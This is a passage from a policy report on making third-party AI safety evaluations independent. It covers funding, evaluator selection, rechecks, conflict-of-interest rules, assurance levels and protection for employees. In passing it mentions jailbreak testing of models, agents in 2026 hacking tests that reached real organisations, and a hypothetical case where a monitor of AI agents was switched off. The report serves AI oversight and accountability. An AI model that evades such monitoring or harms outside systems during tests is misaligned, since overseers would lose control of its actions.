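| EU AI Act, Article 43; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually the provider; a notified body for some biometric systems and regulated products | Provider chooses and normally pays; a public authority replaces the notified body for police and migration biometrics | Notified body must be independent of provider and competitors, with no conflicting consultancy | Declaration of conformity and, for most Annex III uses, a database entry |
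| EU Code of Practice; in use, voluntary | Signatories' most capable general-purpose models, with two exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | Developer chooses; fees not clearly excluded | No financial, operational or management dependence | Sometimes a summary; evaluators control publication within confidentiality limits |
| EU Commission's own evaluations; possible since August 2026 | General-purpose models that the Commission selects | Commission staff or its experts | Commission chooses and pays | Experts must be independent of all AI providers | No duty to publish |
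| Illinois SB 315; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | Independent auditor | Developer chooses and may pay; fee cannot depend on result | No financial interest between auditor and developer; staff conflicts disclosed | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 813; enacted, designation rules due by 2028 | Nobody | Designated verification organisation, if a developer hires one | Developer chooses and may pay; fee cannot depend on result | No operational or management dependence; financial ties must not affect judgment | Designation criteria; no duty to publish audit results |
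| California AB 1405; enacted, registration from 2029 | Nobody; it regulates auditors | Registered auditor | Client chooses and pays a reasonable fee | No relationship likely to impair independence, no self-review, limits on job moves | Register of auditors; report goes to the client |
| New York RAISE Act; in effect from January 2027 | No audit duty | Outside assessors, if the developer uses them | Developer | No rules for an auditor, since none is required | Developer's account of its use of outsiders |
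| Federal FRONTIER Act; in committee in September 2026 | Frontier developers, with duties that vary by size | Licensed private verifiers | Verifiers would compete for work, which suggests that developers would choose and pay | Government could revoke a poor verifier's licence | Model cards |
| White House Accord; signed September 2026, voluntary | Six signatory companies | Outside auditor or evaluator | Company chooses; payment not mentioned | "Independent", without a definition | No promise to publish |

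## Which arrangements would make the testing independent?

Most of these laws leave developers free to choose and pay their examiners, so evaluators, researchers and some legislators have proposed other arrangements. Each reduces some kinds of dependence but leaves others in place. If a neutral fund paid the evaluator, for instance, the developer would still decide how much of the model the evaluator saw. Few of these proposals are in use in AI, so much of the evidence for them comes from other industries.

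### Who pays and who chooses

California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Koivula and Tlaie would replace those contracts with a common AI Assessment Fund. Frontier developers would pay into the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators.

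Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a shared fund. In 2025, the two researchers put capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for each of the top companies, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, and five would raise $50 million to $250 million. Even the lower total is more than three times what METR received in contributions in 2024. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly because competition law can cause problems when rivals pool money.

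A developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending of its own, so the fund would need another measure for it, such as what it spends on training.

A bigger problem is that the fund would have no power over its members. A company that disliked the chosen evaluator could refuse access or stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the first money, which would give the developers' own association some influence over the rules. A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving, but it would need a law.

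Who chooses the evaluator matters even if the developer no longer pays. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so a reputation for leniency no longer helped an auditor get work. A neutral body could do the same in AI by keeping a list of qualified evaluators, removing those with a conflict of interest and picking one of the rest at random. It would first have to decide who qualifies. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on that question, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

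Random assignment is less useful when the list of qualified testers is short. Suppose eight organisations qualify, but only three know enough virology to test for biological risks. If one of the three does other business with the developer and another is busy, only one candidate remains. The developer can then predict who will test its next model, and the tester can expect to be chosen again.

More evaluators would help, but most of the expertise is inside the companies. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification and draw engineers and security researchers into it. That would take time, and if developers chose their verifiers, the market would bring back the problem that random assignment solves.

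Another proposal is to have different organisations write and run the tests. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, has complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that developers give their internal tests to outside organisations, which would run them and publish the results while keeping the questions private. This would make it harder for a developer to choose the most flattering scoring method, but the developer could still leave out the questions its model would answer worst.

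The same proposal cites Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because they value good ratings. AI developers might have less reason to join a similar program, because a safe car protects its buyer, while a model's resistance to misuse mostly protects other people.

### A second tester

The Gujarat reform also included re-checks of a random fifth of the readings, so auditors could not know in advance which ones would be re-checked. Koivula and Tlaie also want a "four-eyes" rule for AI assessments, which would require a second person to check the first person's work.

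Anthropic and OpenAI came closest to this in August 2025, when they published results from testing each other's public models. Each used its own tests and relaxed some safeguards around its models so that the other could test them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did well at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less well in jailbreak tests of their trained-in safeguards.

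The exchange showed that two rivals could give each other enough access to publish unflattering findings about each other's models. But neither company repeated an earlier evaluator's work, and both tested models that were already public. A competitor is also a poor choice for a neutral second tester, because it may want to find faults in a rival's model or may go easy on the rival if it expects the same treatment.

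Re-checks would also have to be more common in AI than they were in Gujarat, because frontier developers release few major models a year. Suppose a neutral body orders a repeat of one evaluation in five, and the second evaluator catches an omitted finding 80% of the time. An evaluator that omits a finding then has a 16% chance of being caught. If it does this in 20 evaluations, the chance of being caught at least once is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or about 97%. If it does so in only four, the chance is about 50%. To deter omissions, the body would probably have to repeat most evaluations.

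Repeating all the tests with a second evaluator would be expensive, because it would require another period of access, more computing power and another team with the right skills. It would be cheaper for the first evaluator to keep complete transcripts and for a second to rescore them. The second evaluator could then spot misclassified results and missing findings, but it would still need to repeat some of the tests to find out what the model would have done if the first team had tried harder.

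A second evaluator could have some effect even if it finished after the model's release. If the first evaluator knows that someone may examine its work a month later, it has a reason to be careful. But a late re-check can't stop the release of a dangerous model.

### The evaluators' letter and AEF-1

Evaluators have also proposed rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's public letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, calls on every frontier AI company to embed evaluators who would examine its models, training, safeguards and oversight, and any serious incident that caused real-world harm.

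Under the letter's first condition, developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, keep full editorial control, and refuse any reward that depends on their findings. The condition does not rule out an ordinary fee, so a developer could provide all of an evaluator's income and still comply, as long as the fee did not depend on the findings.

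Accenture's joint business with Anthropic seems to be the kind of tie the signatories had in mind, as Tom's Guide noted. Since the letter does not define "significant", a consultancy could argue that its sales of one developer's products are a small part of its revenue. Excluding such firms also has a drawback, because they can hire and train people much faster than a nonprofit with a few dozen staff. And some of the evaluators behind the letter would face less competition if developers followed it. Their interest in the outcome is a reason for someone else to set the final rule, but not a reason to reject the condition, which resembles the limits on auditors' other work that followed Enron.

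The signatories also want each company to embed several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from the company staff's. This would make it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly evaluator. It would also let readers see how people who saw the same confidential evidence disagree, which they rarely get to see.

The Forum's AEF-1 standard covers outside evaluations more generally. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The scientist Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its rules on conflicts of interest have serious gaps:

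- The check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- Evaluators must disclose that a developer's competitor owns part of them, but nothing expressly prevents a competitor from controlling them.
- The rules are weak on ties through family, friends and colleagues.
- Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- The standard cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation.

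He illustrates several of these with an invented case. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, then gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator. Their father's charity funds the evaluator, and the siblings had also asked their father to invest in the company. While the brother is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

Bak-Coleman calls the resulting evaluations "clearly captured", but gaps in a policy don't prove that anyone has exploited them or that a particular finding is wrong. The Forum could easily close most of these gaps by requiring evaluators to disclose jobs from the past few years, report job offers immediately and name large donors' holdings. California's AB 1405 already contains a similar rule for auditors who recently worked for the client.

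An evaluator can't close the gap over future access by changing its own rules, because the developer controls that access. Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost" (Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). A developer could reduce the pressure by promising an evaluator access to its next several models whatever the evaluator reports. It could still break that promise unless a contract or a regulator imposed a penalty for doing so.

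Cooling-off periods address job offers from developers to testers. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions. A wait before moving from a developer to an auditor stops people from judging decisions they helped to make. A wait before moving the other way makes testers less likely to use an evaluation to win a job with the developer, but it is harder to achieve, because people may never join an evaluator if they know they will face a year without suitable work when they leave. Paying them during that year would help, and a pooled fund could cover the expense if a small nonprofit could not afford it.

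### The four AI Assurance Levels

None of these rules on money and careers tells readers how thorough an evaluation was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The levels rank audits mainly by how much the auditor, and anyone who reads the report, has to take on trust:

- **AAL-1** is an audit of a particular system within a limited time. The auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about that system.
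- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and less reason to rely on the company's statements. It also covers risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to take still fewer assumptions for granted while examining the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks.
- **AAL-4** involves continuous verification, and the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the conclusions.

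In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended that all frontier developers start there and that those with the most advanced models soon move up to AAL-2. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Charnock and colleagues proposed a separate set of access levels, AL1 to AL3, which specify what a developer gives an evaluator.

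Suppose, for example, that a developer claims to monitor every AI agent its staff use. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might test the monitoring software and accept the company's account of where it runs. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor would also look at internal records and interview staff, and could discover that one team had switched the monitor off. An AAL-4 auditor would also need some way to detect whether the company had falsified the records.

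By these descriptions, METR's recent work at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2 than most earlier testing was, because METR studied the whole research process and interviewed staff. But METR still had to trust Anthropic for some important evidence, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and a single AAL label could hide that reliance.

The labels would be most useful to people who have to act on a report they can't check, such as an insurer or a hospital buying an AI product. If a report were labelled AAL-1, they would know to treat the developer's statements as unverified. But they couldn't tell from the label whether the auditor was independent, because a firm that earned most of its income from one developer could in theory be thorough enough for AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues therefore set separate requirements for independence, including standard contract terms that would stop developers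 from shopping for a favourable auditor.

They also want audit findings to expire. Each report would list the conditions its conclusions depend on, and the conclusions would lapse automatically when a key condition no longer held. If a developer replaced a filter that was in place during an evaluator's test, readers would know that the finding no longer applied. This would have prevented some of the confusion over GPT-5.5, whose safeguards changed after AISI's test. The arrangement depends on the developer reporting changes or an auditor watching for them.

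Deeper audits take more staff time and security work. Brundage and colleagues accept that automation won't remove all of this work, so someone has to decide which systems should get the deeper audits. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who could expect more work if developers adopted its recommendations. These contributors also know better than most people what current evaluations lack.

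### Telling readers what is missing

An evaluator with limited access can still write an honest report if it is free to explain the limits. *Our approach to working with AI companies* sets out METR's principles for such work. On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. CNA reported the proposal the next day. METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

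A full statement about missing evidence covers what the evaluator never saw, what the developer removed from the report, and how each gap affects the conclusions. The third part is the most useful and the easiest to leave out. If an evaluator writes only that "some evidence has been removed for confidentiality", readers can't tell whether the removal matters. If it writes instead that it based its low-risk finding mainly on logs readers can't see, and that it would call the risk uncertain without them, readers know where they are relying on its judgment.

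Both developers now let some evaluators comment on redactions. But OpenAI told Reuters only that evaluators can disclose major ones, so if a report mentions no redactions, OpenAI may have made none or only ones it considered minor. Requiring every report to state the number and kind of redactions, even when there are none, would remove the doubt.

An evaluator will find it harder to disclose what it never saw, because it may not know what exists. Transluce plans to publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, but this covers only records that Transluce knows enough to ask for. Private conversations with the developer's staff are one way to learn about other records, so METR's proposal on interviews also matters for disclosure.

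Readers also need to know what a test is for and which kind of user it represents. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state both, because a test that imitates a typical customer may reveal little about what a skilled attacker could do.

Disclosure puts little burden on developers and doesn't require a new institution. But it leaves the evaluator as dependent as before and only helps readers allow for that dependence. The accounting researchers discussed earlier doubted that investors could do this accurately, even when they knew about a conflict of interest. A statement about missing evidence may be easier to use than one about a conflict, because it identifies which conclusions the gap affects. Nobody has tested whether readers of AI evaluations use such statements.

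### Testers whom nobody invited

Independent researchers can also test a public model without an invitation. They don't need the developer's approval to publish, and they may not care about early access to its next model. But a developer can close their accounts if they break its rules, and some researchers fear being sued.

AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* describes two voluntary commitments that a group of researchers asked companies to make in March 2024. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people for good-faith safety research in the public interest. The technical safe harbour protects such researchers from losing their accounts. Without these protections, researchers had to wait for slow access programmes to approve them or risk a ban. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing legal protection to research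 on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety.

The technical commitment is harder to keep, because someone seeking weapons advice from a model looks much like a researcher testing whether it gives such advice. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reports that the letter's signatories wanted independent reviewers to judge researchers' applications. That would also stop companies from selecting their own evaluators. The reviewers would need time and expertise, and someone posing as a researcher might still be approved.

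A company's promise also cannot protect a researcher from criminal prosecution or from claims by other people whom a test harms. A safe harbour should require researchers to keep their experiments away from outside systems, because agents in the hacking tests of 2026 reached real organisations.

Testers who work without the developer's invitation are about as independent of it as anyone can be, but they usually see only the released product. Their findings come too late to affect the release decision, and their failure to find a problem is weaker evidence of safety than it would be with deeper access. They are most useful for finding individual flaws that the developer and its chosen evaluators missed.

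### Employees who talk to evaluators

Some information can come only from staff, such as a manager's order to ignore a warning. In 2024, AI employees warned in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow because it focuses on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, The Hill reported. Newer laws in California, New York and Illinois may narrow the gap, since a developer that ignores its duties under them is breaking the law, but many serious risks still won't involve a violation.

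The embedded-evaluation letter asks for protection from retaliation, and Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Neither would have settled the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October, because OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for mishandling confidential information. Almost everything useful an employee could tell an evaluator is confidential, so a ban on retaliation does little if the company can treat sharing that information with the evaluator as a leak.

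A workable rule would have to define in advance what employees may share and with whom. For example, a company could let staff discuss any safety concern with an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement, but not customer data or the details of training methods. Employees who followed the rule would be safe, and the company would have a clearer case for firing someone who broke it. The evaluator would also need to speak to employees in private, as METR proposed. OpenAI's limits on Apollo's contact with staff make this difficult.

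Developers would take on some risk, since an evaluator could hear more than it needs and an employee with a personal grievance might exaggerate. The evaluator can guard against exaggeration by looking for supporting records before publishing. If it finds none, it should still be free to report that several employees made the same claim, as long as it labels the claim as unconfirmed.

### Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners

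When Anthropic gave METR its new access, it compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). The daily work is similar, since bank examiners also have desks inside the institution, read internal documents and talk to staff over long periods, so they can notice changes that a short visit would miss.

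US bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. Examiners of national banks can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The agencies they work for can fine a bank, remove its executives or order it to stop an unsafe practice. A bank can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their conclusions. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, has no access to certain categories of information and can't compel anyone to answer. If it thinks a model is too dangerous to release, it can publish that view, but it can't delay the release.

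Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, METR can publish its own assessment. This advantage matters more in AI because no regulator with comparable powers reads the confidential version.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs doubts that six people can keep up with Anthropic's documents, and he thinks the comparison with bank examiners weakens the company's case. He told Global Security Mag that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He regards the present team as a pilot and wants the number of embedded evaluators to grow as models become more capable.

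A small team of evaluators can learn a good deal about common practices but may easily miss one suppressed warning. Suppose 3,000 employees each write one relevant document a week, and each of the six evaluators reads 20 a day. In a five-day week they would read 600 documents, or a fifth of the total. If they chose these at random, they would have a 20% chance of seeing a problem mentioned in a single document and about an 89% chance of seeing one mentioned in ten. Experienced evaluators would do better by choosing what to read, and staff could direct them to important documents.

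AI agents could read what people don't, but METR found several errors when it relied on them at OpenAI. More staff or a narrower question would also help, but extra staff wouldn't have the examiners' legal powers, which only a government can grant. According to Jefferson Public Radio, California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate AI audit. Almost 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

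### The arrangements compared

The last column of the table shows the position in AI in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Dependence it reduces | Evidence for it | Adoption in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Fees paid by the developer under test | Part of the Gujarat reform, which cut false reports; nobody tested it separately | Proposed; Anthropic favours pooled or government money in the long term |
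| Assignment by a neutral body | The developer's power to choose a lenient evaluator | Also part of the Gujarat reform | Not for developers' own evaluations; the European Commission can appoint experts for its own |
| Re-checks by a second evaluator | The first evaluator's freedom to leave things out | Also part of the Gujarat reform | Not routine; Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025 |
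| Limits on other business | An evaluator's interest in selling the developer's products or its own services | Enron's auditor earned more from other work than from the audit; this doesn't measure the effect | In the evaluators' letter; California's AB 1405 will apply a version from 2029 |
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job, and loyalty to a former employer | Mainly reasoning from incentives | Transluce's protocol with OpenAI includes them; AB 1405 restricts recent client staff |
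| AAL-2 audits | Reliance on the company's own statements | METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated its acceleration after reading a private version | Recommended as a near-term goal; some recent embedded work has similar features |
| Statements about missing evidence | Readers' reliance on evidence they don't know is missing | METR's reports show that it is practical; its effect on readers is untested | METR at Anthropic; Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
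| Safe harbour for uninvited testers | The need for a developer's permission | Researchers documented gaps in company policies | Partly, at OpenAI |
| Protection for employees | Managers' control over what evaluators hear | Former OpenAI staff report fear among colleagues; OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR; OpenAI approves Apollo's contacts |
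| Resident examiners with legal powers | The developer's power to refuse access or end the arrangement | Banking offers a working model, but nobody has tested it on AI developers | METR has the desks and much of the access, but no legal powers |
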